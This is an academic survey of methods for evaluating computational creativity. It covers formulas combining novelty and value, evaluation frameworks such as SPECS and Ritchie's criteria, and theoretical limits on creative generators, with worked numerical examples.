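No theorem prover can help with a picture. Penousal Machado and Amílcar Cardoso proposed a formula for evolutionary art that, in its simplest form, is a ratio:

$$\text{aesthetic value} = \frac{\text{image complexity}}{\text{processing complexity}}$$

The ratio favours images that are rich in detail but easy for a viewer to take in. With invented figures, a blank canvas might score 1/1 = 1, television static 10/10 = 1, and a drawing of a fern, whose small leaves repeat the shape of the large ones, 8/2 = 4. The formula avoids rewarding noise because static is hard to process as well as complex. But it doesn't measure what a picture shows or why anyone would want it. Both kinds of complexity also need proxies, which a search could exploit.

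Colton and Wiggins describe a formula with a narrower purpose. An evolutionary program arranged hundreds of rectangles into scenes resembling the Manhattan skyline, and a hand-written fitness function scored each scene by correlations between the rectangles' size, shape, colour and location. The researchers then gave HR the concepts behind this function and had it invent ten new fitness functions. One of these favoured having more buildings in the centre, and the program evolved a scene with buildings on top of one another. Although nobody had asked for this, Colton and Wiggins welcomed it as the kind of surprise that computational creativity needs.

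They also mention that in their evolutionary work, images in the second-highest tenth by fitness often attracted more interest than those in the top tenth, and that less fit images are often more interesting in unpredictable ways. This is an informal observation by people who knew the systems well, not an experiment with independent viewers. If it holds more widely, a fitness function may be good at rejecting poor images but bad at ranking good ones. A designer could use it as a minimum requirement, as with novelty scores, and use another method to choose among the images that pass.

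Learning from a person's choices avoids having to state the criteria. In 1994 Shumeet Baluja and colleagues applied this idea to evolutionary art by training a neural network on a user's ratings of images, so that it could rate new images in the user's place. Reward models use the same idea, usually with preferences from many people, and both are less reliable on outputs unlike their training examples. Evolution produces such images, and the network's rating errors can go unnoticed until the user looks at the results again.

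### Frameworks for evaluators

Several researchers have tried to specify what human evaluators should assess. *Creativity vs quality* (Jordanous, 2018) summarises two measures of quality that Alison Pease, Daniel Winterstein and Simon Colton proposed in 2001. For the emotional response measure, judges rate how strongly an output affected them, positively or negatively. For the pragmatic measure, they rate how well it meets an aim, using marking criteria that the evaluator has to supply. The stock verse about rain could score badly on the first measure and well on the second. Pease and colleagues also proposed comparing output from methods that the program can change as it runs with output from methods that it can't. If the program's self-evaluation is useful, the changeable methods should produce better output.

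Marking criteria that suit one purpose can fail for another, even within a single domain. Jordanous gives the example of *Chicken Chicken Chicken*, a mock scientific paper with no scientific content. It fails every normal test for a research paper, but readers value it as a joke about academic publishing. Brown (2009), in *Computational Artistic Creativity and its Evaluation*, considered whether an established scale for the creativity of products would work for art. The scale has nine facets, including whether a product is logical, useful and understandable. He found that it fit art only partly. Some artists deliberately break the rules of their discipline, for example, and works of art are rarely "user-friendly".

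The IDEA model, which Colton, John Charnley and Pease proposed in 2011, describes a work's effect on its audience instead of setting criteria for the work. It measures how much each person likes the work and how much effort they are willing to spend on it. These two measures let an evaluator distinguish a pleasant tune that people forget at once from a difficult novel that many readers dislike but keep arguing about. Keeping each person's rating also helps, because if half of an audience gives a poem +1 for liking and the other half gives it −1, the average is 0, the same as if everyone had been indifferent.

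Jordanous's own method, the Standardised Procedure for Evaluating Creative Systems (SPECS), requires researchers to state what they mean by creativity, turn that into explicit standards, and test the system against them. The recommended definition has 14 components, including value, originality, spontaneity, and active involvement and persistence. Which components matter most depends on the domain. Improvising musicians put social communication and interaction above the correctness of the notes, whereas a program that derives mathematical proofs has to be accurate.

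Jordanous (2014) compared SPECS with four other methods in *Stepping Back to Progress Forwards* by showing developers of musical improvisation systems the results of each method without saying whose it was. Two developers ranked all five methods, and SPECS with the 14 components came first for one and second for the other. The two developers who evaluated it in detail found its results extremely useful, although one worried about how long it would take to understand the components. This is weak evidence because so few developers took part, and it concerns what developers find helpful, not whether audiences would agree with the results. Stating a standard openly lets other people criticise it but does not ensure that the standard is a good one.

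All these methods need value ratings from somewhere. In *Using online networks to analyse the value of electronic music*, Jordanous, Allington and Dueck (2014) looked for them in how musicians behave on SoundCloud, a music-sharing site. They draw on the sociological view that cultural value is a belief that artists, critics and audiences produce together, which would make the follows, likes and comments that musicians give one another direct evidence of value. In an early sample of 1,500 users, they ranked accounts by how many others in the sample followed them. An account in the name of Justin Timberlake came 20th, although it had more than 400,000 followers across the site, so even on a single site, a musician's rank depends on whose opinions count. The researchers hoped that creative programs might eventually use such a method to judge their own work. However, a program would have to publish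 a piece and wait for a score, and a follow may express admiration for the musician rather than for a particular track.

### Creativity versus quality

A program can raise the quality of its output by imitating good work more closely, so measuring quality is not enough to measure creativity. Jordanous warns that researchers often confuse the two. In a 2011 survey, Jordanous examined 75 programs that their makers presented as creative. The makers of 26 programs discussed how creative they were, while the makers of 32 evaluated only quality or accuracy. For three of those 32, the makers described the evaluation as a test of creativity. Another 16 programs had no evaluation.

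Tom Collins and colleagues proposed a "creativity metric" for a program that harmonises music. It measured how similar the output was to the examples in the program's knowledge base, so close copies would have scored very well. Collins and colleagues were cautious about calling the program creative before people had listened to its music. Human judges may not settle the matter either. One participant in Jordanous's studies reported "really struggling to distinguish" liking a piece from thinking it creative, and another fell back on rating how much they liked the music.

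Jordanous concludes that quality is necessary for creativity but not sufficient. Selecting or training on quality alone should make a program's output more successful, and possibly more conventional.

### Leaving value out of the definition

Dorin and Korb respond to these difficulties by removing value from the definition of creativity. They define creativity as introducing and using a new "framework", which is a partly random procedure for generating things. The new framework must be relatively likely to produce patterns that existing frameworks are less likely to produce. If existing ways of writing yield a certain kind of poem once in 10,000 attempts and a new method yields it once in five, the new method is creative under this definition even if nobody likes the poems.

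Dorin and Korb argue mainly that people assign value when they receive a work, which may be long after its creation, so value can't be part of what made the activity creative. Van Gogh and Copernicus were unpopular at the height of their powers. Critics and historians have long underestimated women's contributions to art and science, and Dorin and Korb think it would be perverse to conclude that those contributions were less creative. They add that separating value from creativity lets us speak of both valued and unvalued creativity.

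These examples are strong evidence against equating value with popularity, but weaker evidence against requiring value in a broader sense, because someone could reply that Van Gogh's paintings were already valuable and buyers failed to see it. Dorin and Korb's definition also has trouble excluding nonsense. They discuss Racter, a program that filled templates with randomly chosen words. Its text seemed original at first but soon bored readers. They argue that randomness usually supplies novelty within a narrow range, which is quickly exhausted. That explains why the thousandth page of random words is not creative, but the definition still seems to count the first program that printed such pages as creative, because it made a previously rare pattern very common.

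Colton and Wiggins leave value out of their definition of computational creativity research for a different reason. Requiring value as defined in advance could exclude work on programs that invent their own measures of value and argue for them, as HR did in a small way with the fitness functions. They prefer to speak of the impact of creative acts, but still assume that researchers want their programs to produce valuable things.

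Someone then has to judge value when deciding what to keep. Like Boden, Brown argues that a creative program has to prune its possibilities as it works, and he has "very grave doubts" that programs can do this for art. If the program can't prune them, a person has to make the selection. Colton and Wiggins note that in many projects the program's author examines the output carefully and picks out the best examples, a practice they discuss under the name "curation coefficient". Lenat did much the same with EURISKO's heuristics every morning.

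Dorin and Korb could accept all this, since they offer their definition as a tool for analysis, not a plan for building creative programs. But anyone who builds such a program has to choose a standard of value. If a programmer generates a thousand poems and publishes five, that standard is implicit in the selection, and readers can't examine it unless they also see some of the other 995.

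## The conflict between novelty and usefulness, and formulas for combining them

A rule for combining novelty and usefulness matters only when the two conflict. If the most novel of a thousand poems were also the best, any sensible rule would pick it. Designers usually expect a conflict, but the term can mean more than one thing. It can mean that the more novel ideas in an ordinary batch tend to be less useful, which is a negative correlation. Or it can mean only that no available idea is both the most novel and the most useful, so choosing more of one means accepting less of the other. This can happen even if novelty and usefulness are unrelated across the batch.

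### Correlations in batches of ideas

Chan and Schunn (2023), in *The Importance of Separating Appropriateness into Impact and Feasibility*, found no general trade-off in 318 proposals from OpenIDEO, a website where the public suggests solutions to social problems. For each of five problems, at least six people with relevant training or experience rated every proposal from 1 to 6 on novelty, impact and feasibility. Impact meant how much the proposal would help if it worked, and feasibility meant how easily someone could carry it out. Among the proposals for making elections more accessible, a long research project on the ideal polling place scored 4.3 for impact and 2.2 for feasibility, while having children accompany their parents to vote scored 2.3 and 4.0.

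Novelty ratings correlated at 0.25 with impact and 0.00 with feasibility. The same people gave all three ratings, so those who liked a proposal overall may have scored it higher on both novelty and impact. Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with a strong trade-off.

The relationship between novelty and usefulness differs in other sets of ideas. *Toward a General Factor of Disruptiveness*, which covers 662 ideas, reports that feasibility tended to decrease with novelty and increase with value. It also describes a weak correlation between novelty and value as a widely replicated result. *CreativityNeuro* (2026), which adjusts a language model's weights to make its answers more original, found a much clearer conflict when the unadjusted model suggested alternative uses for everyday objects. Utility had a correlation of −0.49 with originality and −0.64 with surprise.

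The task probably explains much of the difference. The most useful thing to do with a brick is to build a wall, so asking for other uses leads people and models to less useful ideas. The OpenIDEO contributors had a problem to solve and had often worked out their proposals in some detail, which would have removed many of the novel but useless ones. The definition of usefulness also matters, because Chan and Schunn's raters judged each proposal's impact assuming that it worked.

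Selection can even create a trade-off where none existed. Suppose novelty and value are unrelated and every combination of scores between 0 and 1 is equally common. Among ideas whose two scores add up to more than 1, the correlation is −0.5, because an idea with little novelty is included only if its value is high. Studies of published poems or funded projects use samples selected in this way.

The starting point of an idea also seems to affect the balance between novelty and usefulness. In four experiments, people who began with familiar content came up with more useful but less novel ideas, and people who began with new content did the reverse. Starting from a mixture of the two gave the best balance. Chan and Schunn also studied starting points, using the sources of inspiration that contributors cited. Proposals whose sources were further from the problem had less impact (about 0.14 points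 per standard deviation of distance) but were not significantly more novel or less feasible. Proposals that combined very different sources tended to be less feasible but no lower in impact, a difference that a single "usefulness" rating would have hidden.

### Trade-offs at the frontier

An idea is on the frontier if no other available idea improves on its novelty or usefulness without being worse on the other. By definition, then, moving along the frontier toward more novelty always means less usefulness. A designer needs to know where the frontier lies and whether the generator is near it. A generator well short of the frontier can improve in both novelty and usefulness at once.

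*CreativityNeuro* tested whether its method, which raised originality but lowered utility, had moved the frontier outwards. It measured the hypervolume of the answers, which is the volume of the rating space containing every point that at least one answer equals or exceeds on all ratings. A larger hypervolume suggests an outward move. The hypervolume was 15.2% larger after the adjustment, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18), so the method may only have traded utility for originality.

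Comparing generators can also give a different result from comparing ideas. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2025) gave 35 language models pairs of unrelated things, such as photosynthesis and bread. In one task, the models connected the pair through a chain of true statements. In another, they blended the pair by finding an abstract description that fits both. Models that found more original connections also found valid blends more often (r = 0.48). Differences in general competence would produce such a correlation even if each model's more original attempts failed more often.

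### Chef Watson and Varshney's limit

*A Big Data Approach to Computational Creativity* (2013) describes IBM's Chef Watson, which invents recipes and scores each one for novelty, measured as Bayesian surprise, and for predicted pleasantness. Its designers want both scores to be high. The later journal article, also called *A big data approach to computational creativity*, reports that the system, with a novel and flavourful recipe, passed a test based on consensual assessment, in which experts rate creativity by their own standards. That recipe shows that the system can achieve both, but not how much flavour it usually gives up for novelty.

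Lav Varshney, who led the work, then asked how well any such system could do. *Mathematical limit theorems for computational creativity* (2019) starts from an inspiration set (the earlier artefacts in a domain) and a function that gives the quality of each artefact. Novelty is how much adding a new artefact changes the distribution of the set. The resulting limit resembles the capacity–cost relationship in information theory. A radio link can carry more information if it uses more power, and the capacity–cost function gives the link's highest possible rate for each limit on average power.

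The corresponding problem for a generator is to choose the probabilities $p$ with which it produces each artefact $a$. It should maximise average novelty $s(a)$ while keeping average quality $q(a)$ at or above some level $Q$:

$$N(Q) = \max_{p:\ \mathbb{E}_p[q(a)]\, \geq\, Q} \ \mathbb{E}_p[s(a)]$$

The direction of the trade-off follows directly from this formulation. Raising $Q$ rules out some generators and admits no new ones, so the best achievable novelty can only fall or stay level. The theorem's main contribution is to show the shape of the curve and what shifts it, above all the maturity of the domain. According to *A Banal Account of a Safety-Creativity Tradeoff in Generative AI* (Varshney and Varshney, 2023), a young domain has a small inspiration set and many unexplored concepts, so more combinations of quality and novelty are possible.

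The size of the set matters because a new item changes the distribution of a large set less than that of a small one. Suppose the set contains nine different recipes and a cook adds a tenth that is unlike any of them. The share of each old recipe falls from 1/9 to 1/10, and the relative entropy of the old distribution with respect to the new one is $\log_2(10/9)$, or about 0.15 bits. If the set contains 999 recipes, adding one more gives only about 0.0014 bits. In the opposite direction, the relative entropy is infinite in both cases because the old distribution gave the new recipe a probability of zero. Chef Watson's designers call this the problem of unseen elements and consider it critical because they aim to create things nobody has seen before.

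The limit applies to average novelty and quality, so a generator could do well on both by alternating between wild ideas and safe ones, without ever producing an idea that is both new and good. The limit also depends on having a quality function, although Varshney extends the result to functions estimated from samples and to audiences with diverse tastes. It describes the best possible generator, and a University of Illinois project description lists the question of whether existing systems come close to it as further work.

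*CreativityNeuro* cites the theorem as predicting the negative correlations in its data, but a limit on the best generator implies nothing about the correlation in an ordinary batch. *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025) seems right to describe the result more narrowly, as a mathematical limit on Bayesian surprise when combined with measures of quality.

Varshney and Varshney apply the same reasoning to safety. A safety requirement rules out some artefacts, so it shrinks the range of possible combinations and makes creativity harder. They acknowledge that people are often more creative under constraints. *Calibrated Surprise* (2026) goes further and argues that constraints produce surprise. If a piece of writing must satisfy every requirement of plot, character and tone, very few options remain, and they are the ones a reader would have been least likely to predict without the constraints.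 Its example is *The Godfather*, which presented criminals as dignified when audiences expected them to be contemptible.

These views can be reconciled. A constraint cannot add options, so it cannot help a generator that already finds the best ones. But most writers and programs fall far short of this, and a constraint may stop them from settling for the first phrase they come up with. The stronger claim in *Calibrated Surprise*, that meeting all the constraints is mathematically incompatible with mediocrity, does not follow. The correct answer to a long multiplication is extremely rare among random strings of digits, but it is not surprising to someone who can multiply. Greeting-card verse also has to meet many constraints, and the lines that meet them are often predictable.

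### Cropley's ceiling for language models

David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, has argued for a much more specific limit. Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, explains the reasoning. A language model chooses each word according to its probability in context. After "The cat sat on the", the word "mat" is effective because it fits but has little novelty because everyone expects it. "Red wrench" would be novel but would probably make no sense. Cropley therefore treats novelty as the inverse of effectiveness and defines creativity as their product. With effectiveness $e$ between 0 and 1, this gives

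$$C = e(1 - e)$$

which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when $e$ is one half. Cropley places 0.25 at the boundary between everyday amateur creativity and professional work, and concludes that language models can't cross it without a new architecture.

The result depends entirely on the assumption that novelty equals $1 - e$. If the frontier were the quarter circle $n^2 + e^2 = 1$ instead, where $n$ is novelty, the same product would reach 0.5. Dolan notes that the linear relationship is a simplification and that the analysis doesn't cover every way of prompting a model or editing its output.

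A deeper problem is that the argument moves from individual words to whole works. How well a word fits its sentence is weak evidence of how good the poem is, and a new idea can be expressed in very predictable words. In a study by Saakyan and colleagues, writers judged some expressions creative even though their wording was fairly common. If improbability ruled out effectiveness, the 0.25 limit would also apply to human poets, since every human sentence has a probability under some language model too.

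Cropley cites studies in which stories and solutions from AI ranked between the 40th and 50th percentiles of human work. These figures apply only to the models and tasks tested. On Schapiro and colleagues' tasks, 75 people recruited online scored below nearly all of the 35 models. The people connected the pair with a factual chain 22.1% of the time, against an average of 59.0% for the models, and found a valid blend 12.8% of the time, against 43.4%. They were not professional writers or inventors, so the comparison doesn't show that models exceed experts. But the way language models choose words doesn't limit them to amateur-level work.

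### Four ideas and five rules

Suppose a generator produces four ideas with these novelty and value scores: A (0.9, 0.2), B (0.6, 0.5), C (0.3, 0.9) and D (0.95, 0.05). No idea beats another on both, so the choice depends on the rule for combining the two scores.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.00 | C |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.05 | B |
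| Value of at least 0.15, then highest novelty | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | rejected | A |
| Novelty alone | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.95 | D |
| Inverted U on novelty, $4n(1-n)$ | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.19 | B |

A sum lets a high score on one count make up for a low score on the other, so even D, which is almost worthless, comes close to A and B. If novelty has a weight of $\lambda$ and value a weight of $1 - \lambda$, C scores highest when $\lambda$ is below about 0.54, A when it is between 0.54 and 0.75, and D when it is above 0.75. No weight puts B first, even though B is fairly good on both counts. The average of A and C is 0.6 for novelty and 0.55 for value, so at every weight either A or C scores higher than B.

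Multiplying novelty by usefulness rewards balance and gives 0 to any idea that scores 0 on either. This works only if 0 means that the quality is absent, which *Towards Defining, Measuring, and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications* (2026) explicitly requires of its scores. Many rating scales start at 1. On a scale from 1 to 6, a useless idea with the highest novelty gets 1 × 6 = 6, the same as an idea rated 2 for one quality and 3 for the other. Anyone who multiplies such ratings should first subtract 1 from each.

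With a floor, the result depends on where the designer sets it. The rule picks A at 0.15, B at 0.25, and C at 0.6. Schapiro and colleagues use the most extreme version, in which an attempt that fails the task's requirements gets 0 on every dimension, and they average the dimensions of those that pass. This keeps nonsense from earning credit for originality, but a valid attempt also gets 0 if the judge wrongly rejects it.

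The reward of Albalak and colleagues, which multiplies novelty by a smoothed threshold on quality, can behave like either a product or a floor, depending on its settings. With the threshold at 0.4 and a gradual rise ($\tau = 0.1$), the four ideas score 0.11, 0.44, 0.30 and 0.03, so B ranks first. With the threshold at 0.15 and a sharp rise ($\tau = 0.02$), A ranks first with 0.83. Two teams using the same formula with different settings could therefore train their generators towards quite different work.

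### The inverted U

The last rule in the table rewards a moderate amount of novelty. It comes from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne's 1960 theory that aesthetic pleasure peaks at intermediate novelty and complexity. Listeners find a tune dull if they have heard it a thousand times and unpleasant if it has no recognisable pattern. Psychologists call the curve relating pleasure to novelty the Wundt curve, after Wilhelm Wundt. *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (2026) connects Berlyne's theory with its own reward for image generation.

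Rob Saunders and John Gero used this curve for simulated "curious agents", which look for images that differ moderately from those they have already seen. Creative Adversarial Networks, an art-generation method that Ahmed Elgammal and colleagues published in 2017, has a similar aim but doesn't specify a curve. One network learns from existing paintings to recognise art and identify its style. Another generates images and is rewarded when the first classifies an image as art but can't identify its style. Rewarding images that are recognised as art keeps them close to known art, while rewarding those that are hard to classify pushes them away from known styles. However, an image that blends two familiar styles could also be hard to classify, so it could be rewarded without being very new.

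In the four-idea example, the inverted U ranks B first without using its value. This helps when value can't be measured, but it penalises high novelty even when the idea is excellent. An idea with 0.95 for both novelty and value would score 0.19, the same as D. The curve's formula is Cropley's multiplied by four. If value falls in a straight line as novelty rises, multiplying the two gives an inverted U. Where that assumption fails, as it seems to in Chan and Schunn's proposals, value is worth measuring separately.

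### How people combine the two

In *Are Creative Ideas Novel and Useful?*, Diedrich, Benedek and colleagues (2015) collected ideas from 1,500 people who completed a verbal task and a drawing task. Eighteen judges rated the ideas for novelty, usefulness or creativity. Novelty predicted the creativity ratings better than usefulness did, and usefulness made a difference only among highly novel ideas.

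A simple sum cannot produce that pattern, because it gives usefulness the same effect at every level of novelty. A product comes closer, since an extra point of usefulness adds more when novelty is high. But a product treats the two symmetrically, whereas the judges put novelty first. Requiring a minimum level of novelty and then ranking by usefulness would match their judgments more closely. With a minimum of 0.5, that rule rejects C and picks B.

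The choices on OpenIDEO followed a different order. Separate expert panels had shortlisted about 12% of the proposals for further development, and Chan and Schunn tested which ratings predicted the panels' decisions. In a model that included all three ratings, impact was the strongest predictor (a coefficient of 0.88), followed by feasibility (0.56) and novelty (0.39), which was not statistically significant. The estimates are uncertain enough that novelty could have mattered as much as feasibility, but there is no sign that it mattered most.

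These results probably differ because the judges were asked different questions. Diedrich and colleagues' judges rated how creative each idea was, while the OpenIDEO panels chose which ideas deserved more work. Neither set of judgments is wrong, but a developer who trains a generator on creativity ratings is likely to get more novelty than one who trains it on funding or publication decisions.

Some researchers add surprise as a third quantity. Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, defines creativity as the product of novelty, utility and surprise, which are based on the criteria for granting a patent. If people can't distinguish surprise from novelty, multiplying by both counts novelty twice. In the four-idea example, giving each idea a surprise score equal to its novelty leaves B in first place but moves A from third to second, ahead of C.

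Salamanca, Gómez-Marín and Jordà, in *The Dynamic Creativity of Proto-artifacts in Generative Computational Co-creation*, tested whether listeners need all three criteria of novelty, surprise and value. They asked 43 people to imagine they were producing an album and to rate 20 one-minute excerpts of electronic music on each criterion, using a six-point scale. The listeners did not know that a program had composed the music. After three listeners were excluded for inconsistent answers, the average ratings were 4.12 for value, 3.86 for surprise and 3.72 for novelty. Value was rated significantly higher than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other, and the researchers conclude that value and novelty are enough for judging unfinished work.

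Similar averages for novelty and surprise are weak evidence that one of the ratings is redundant, because the averages can match even if listeners give high novelty and high surprise to completely different pieces. The correlation between the two ratings of each piece would be a better guide. The study was about which qualities to measure, so it leaves open whether to add or multiply them.

### Weights as an audience's preferences

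The value of a unit of novelty depends on who will use the output, so no formula can settle it. Bhattacharjya's *Preference Models for Creative Artifacts and Systems* uses decision analysis to treat the rule for combining novelty and usefulness as a model of one evaluator's preferences. Two poems lie on the same indifference curve if the evaluator likes them equally, and the rule should reproduce those curves. A weight of 0.7 on novelty then describes that evaluator's preferences rather than creativity in general.

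This approach makes the assumptions behind a formula easier to check. Robert Sternberg and colleagues scored cartoon captions by adding up ratings for cleverness, humour and originality. Bhattacharjya points out that adding the ratings assumes a judge's willingness to trade humour for originality doesn't depend on how clever the caption is. He doubts this, because a judge may give up humour more readily in a clever caption than in one that has only humour. He suspects that such preferences are common for creative work, and suggests multiplicative rules and more flexible functions whose value stays low until novelty and quality are both high.

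The ranking depends on how the scores are transformed before they are added, as well as on the weights. Bhattacharjya considers it reasonable that a rise in novelty from 0.8 to 0.9 should count for more than a rise from 0.2 to 0.3, and squaring each score before adding is one way to achieve that. With equal weights, however, squaring changes the choice among the four ideas from C to D, a nearly worthless idea that wins by 0.905 to 0.90.

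Bhattacharjya simulated a program that recommends the item with the highest average of novelty and quality, to estimate how much value users lose when a recommender misjudges their preferences. The user's real preferences were also a weighted sum, but with different weights or with scores raised to a power. When the weights or the power differed greatly from what the program assumed, the user lost around 10% to 12% of the value of the best available item. The simulated scores were random and independent. The loss could be larger if users multiply the scores instead of adding them, or if someone trains a generator on the wrong rule, since training changes which items exist to choose from.

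Asking people to choose between complete outputs reveals their rule more directly than asking them for weights. If readers regularly prefer poems like B to poems like A and C, no weighted sum of the raw scores matches their choices, and the developer needs a product or a floor.

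## Ritchie's criteria for judging a whole program

A product of scores or a minimum score can rank the poems in a batch, but a developer may also want to judge the program that wrote them. One good poem is weak evidence of a good program if the other 999 are gibberish or if the program copied it. *Assessing Creativity* (Ritchie, 2001) proposed 14 criteria that apply to a whole set of outputs. *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program* (Ritchie, 2007) revised two of them and added four.

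The criteria depend on what a program produces and the examples it was based on, not on how it works. Ritchie wants to find out by experiment which mechanisms lead to creative behaviour, and the experiment would be circular if the definition of creativity already required a mechanism such as analogy.

### Sets, ratings and thresholds

The framework starts with three sets. $B$ contains everything the program could output, which for a poetry program means every string of words and punctuation. $R$ contains the outputs it actually produced. $I$, the inspiring set, contains the known examples that guided the program's construction.

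People then rate each result from 0 to 1 for typicality (is this a poem?) and for value (is it a good one?). Critics of human poetry rarely need to judge typicality, but programs often fail to produce the right kind of thing. The children who tested JAPE, the riddle generator, answered both questions by saying whether each output was a joke and how funny it was.

The criteria use four thresholds. A result is typical if its typicality rating is at least $\alpha$, untypical if that rating is at most $\beta$, and good if its value rating is at least $\gamma$. The program passes a criterion if its score on that criterion exceeds $\theta$.

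Ritchie does not have people rate novelty directly, because they would compare a poem with everything they have read, and their ratings would measure whether it is new to the culture. He wants to know whether it is new to the program, which is Boden's P-creativity. He therefore splits novelty into two comparisons. A result can depart from the norms of its kind (low typicality), and it can be absent from $I$ (not a copy). A competent new sonnet is novel only in the second sense, and an eccentric poem that the program reproduces from $I$ is novel only in the first.

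Low typicality is an ambiguous sign, because a shopping list and a bold experimental poem would both be untypical as poems, and only the value rating distinguishes them. The inspiring set can also be hard to identify. For machine learning, *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) takes it to be the works used in training or generation, which outsiders often can't inspect.

### The 18 criteria and a worked case

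Ritchie sorts the criteria into groups by the kind of success they measure:

| Group | Criteria | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Basic success | 1, 2, 9 | Average typicality; share of results that are typical; share of $I$ that the program reproduces |
| Unrestrained quality | 3, 4 | Average value; share of results that are good |
| Conventional skill | 5 | Share of typical results that are good |
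| Unconventional skill | 6, 7, 8a | Good untypical results as a share of all results, of untypical results, and of good results |
| Avoiding replication | 10a | Share of results that are not in $I$ |
| Basic success, avoiding replication | 11, 13, 15 | Average typicality of new results; new typical results as a share of all results and of new results |
| Unrestrained quality, avoiding replication | 12, 14, 16 | The same three measures for value |
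| Conventional skill, avoiding replication | 17 | Share of new results that are good and typical |
| Unconventional skill, avoiding replication | 18 | Share of new results that are good and untypical |

Ritchie includes criterion 9, which rewards copying, because reproducing known work can be a sensible early goal, even if rewarding it looks odd in a test of creativity. If AM had only rediscovered familiar mathematics, it would still have shown one way a computer could reach those concepts.

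Suppose a program writes ten poems. Five are typical and good, including two copied from $I$. One is untypical and good, two are untypical and bad, and two are typical and bad. Let $V$ be the set of six good poems, $U$ the set of three untypical poems, and $\text{ratio}(X,Y)$ the size of $X$ divided by the size of $Y$.

| Criterion | Formula | Score | Passes at $\theta = 0.5$? |
|---|---|---|---|
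| 4 | $\text{ratio}(V,\,R)$ | 6/10 = 0.6 | yes |
| 6 | $\text{ratio}(V \cap U,\,R)$ | 1/10 = 0.1 | no |
| 7 | $\text{ratio}(V \cap U,\,U)$ | 1/3 | no |
| 8a | $\text{ratio}(V \cap U,\,V)$ | 1/6 | no |
| 10a | $1 - \text{ratio}(I \cap R,\,R)$ | 8/10 = 0.8 | yes |
| 18 | $\text{ratio}((V \cap U) - I,\,R - I)$ | 1/8 | no |

Of these six criteria, the program passes only 4 and 10a. These results show that it writes mostly good poems and mostly avoids copying but rarely succeeds with anything unusual, which is more useful to know than a single creativity score.

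The pass marks are less informative because they change with $\theta$. Lowering $\theta$ to 0.3 adds criterion 7, and lowering it to 0.15 adds 8a. At 0.05 the program passes all six. Raising $\theta$ to 0.65 leaves only 10a, and at 0.8 the program passes nothing. Using one $\theta$ for every criterion also makes little sense, because it is unremarkable for half of a program's poems to be good but would be extraordinary for half to be both good and untypical.

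The other thresholds matter as much. Ritchie describes a study in which Haenen and Rauchas had people rate 21 computer-generated melodies. Sixteen melodies counted as good when $\gamma$ was set at the middle of the scale, which the researchers had labelled "indistinct melody, not very interesting", but only eight did when $\gamma$ was set at the average rating for human melodies. This change lowers the score on criterion 4 from 0.76 to 0.38, enough to reverse the verdict at $\theta = 0.5$. Pablo Gervás found similar sensitivity when he applied the criteria to computer-written poems.

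Criterion 18 leaves copies out of its denominator, so a program that copied nine poems and wrote one good untypical one would score a perfect 1. Only a criterion such as 10a would reveal the copying. But criterion 10a counts only exact copies, so if the other three typical good poems in the example each differed from a poem in $I$ by a single word, the score would still be 0.8. Ritchie suggests treating anything within a chosen distance of $I$ as a copy, which would lower the score to 0.5, but someone would have to choose that distance.

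### A repertoire that people used as a checklist

Researchers who applied the original 14 criteria treated them as a checklist in which every item had equal status. Ritchie had meant them as a repertoire that evaluators could select from, add to or modify. Some of the criteria conflict, since criterion 2 rewards typical results and criterion 6 rewards untypical ones. Ritchie did approve of the researchers' decision to ignore $\theta$ and report the scores themselves as a profile of the program.

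Ritchie was less happy that some of them kept the formulas but changed their inputs. Pereira and colleagues tested Dupond, a program that paraphrases sentences by swapping words, with two definitions of value. In one version of the program, half the paraphrases were good if value meant keeping the original meaning, but only one in twenty were good if it meant being easier to understand. They also tested Divago, which blends concepts such as "horse" and "bird". They defined value as how well a blend met the goal that already guided Divago's search, and every result in its domain of imaginary creatures received the maximum score. They also defined typicality as closeness to $I$, which nearly merges the two halves of novelty Ritchie had separated.

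None of these definitions is wrong in itself. But a high score for Divago on criterion 4 means that its search worked, while a reader would naturally think it means that people liked its creatures.

### The fine-tuning test

A program can also score well because its designer built the answers in. *The Effect of Input Knowledge on Creativity* (Colton, Pease and Ritchie, 2001) proposes a test for this, based on Karl Popper's objection to ad hoc explanations. Someone who claims that a rat died from eating poison needs evidence besides the dead rat, such as poison in its stomach. Similarly, if a designer adds a rule so that a program will produce a particular theorem, the theorem is poor evidence that the rule is good. Other valuable results from the rule would be better evidence.

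The test removes part of the program's knowledge, $K'$, and runs the program again. The evaluator lists the good results that have disappeared and sorts them into reinventions, which were in $I$, and new results. If only reinventions have disappeared, $K'$ is fine-tuned. If some new results have disappeared too, the degree of fine-tuning is

$$ft(K') = \frac{\text{reinventions lost}}{\text{new good results lost}}$$

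A value above 1 means that $K'$ contributes more to reproducing known work than to finding new work. The program in the worked case wrote two good copies and four good new poems. If removing a rhyming rule loses only the two copies, the rule is fine-tuned. If removing it also loses one of the good new poems, $ft$ is 2, and if it loses all four, $ft$ is 0.5.

Colton and colleagues suggest judging the whole program by the highest $ft$ of any subset of its knowledge, or by the share of its knowledge that belongs to some fine-tuned subset. Either measure could rarely be calculated exactly because there are too many subsets. AM's heuristics alone form more than $10^{72}$. They did not run the test on AM, but they argue that it would show some fine-tuning, because at least one heuristic seemed to exist only so that AM could rediscover numbers. They contrast this with a rule in HR, the later mathematics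 program, that was inspired by elements of a group that are their own inverses but led HR to the square numbers in number theory.

This test seems more informative than counting copies because it shows what each piece of knowledge contributes. It still requires a complete record of $I$, so its inventors recommend it mainly to people who are still building a program and can write down their examples as they go.

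### Colton's creative tripod

Fine-tuning concerns what goes into a program, but the test is still based on results. Colton (2008), in *Creativity Versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems*, argues that people also care about process, at least in visual art. He tells of a buyer who forgets which of two dot paintings represents friendships and buys neither. He also describes a vicious circle in which people assume software can't be creative, rate its work poorly for that reason, and then treat the poor work as proof.

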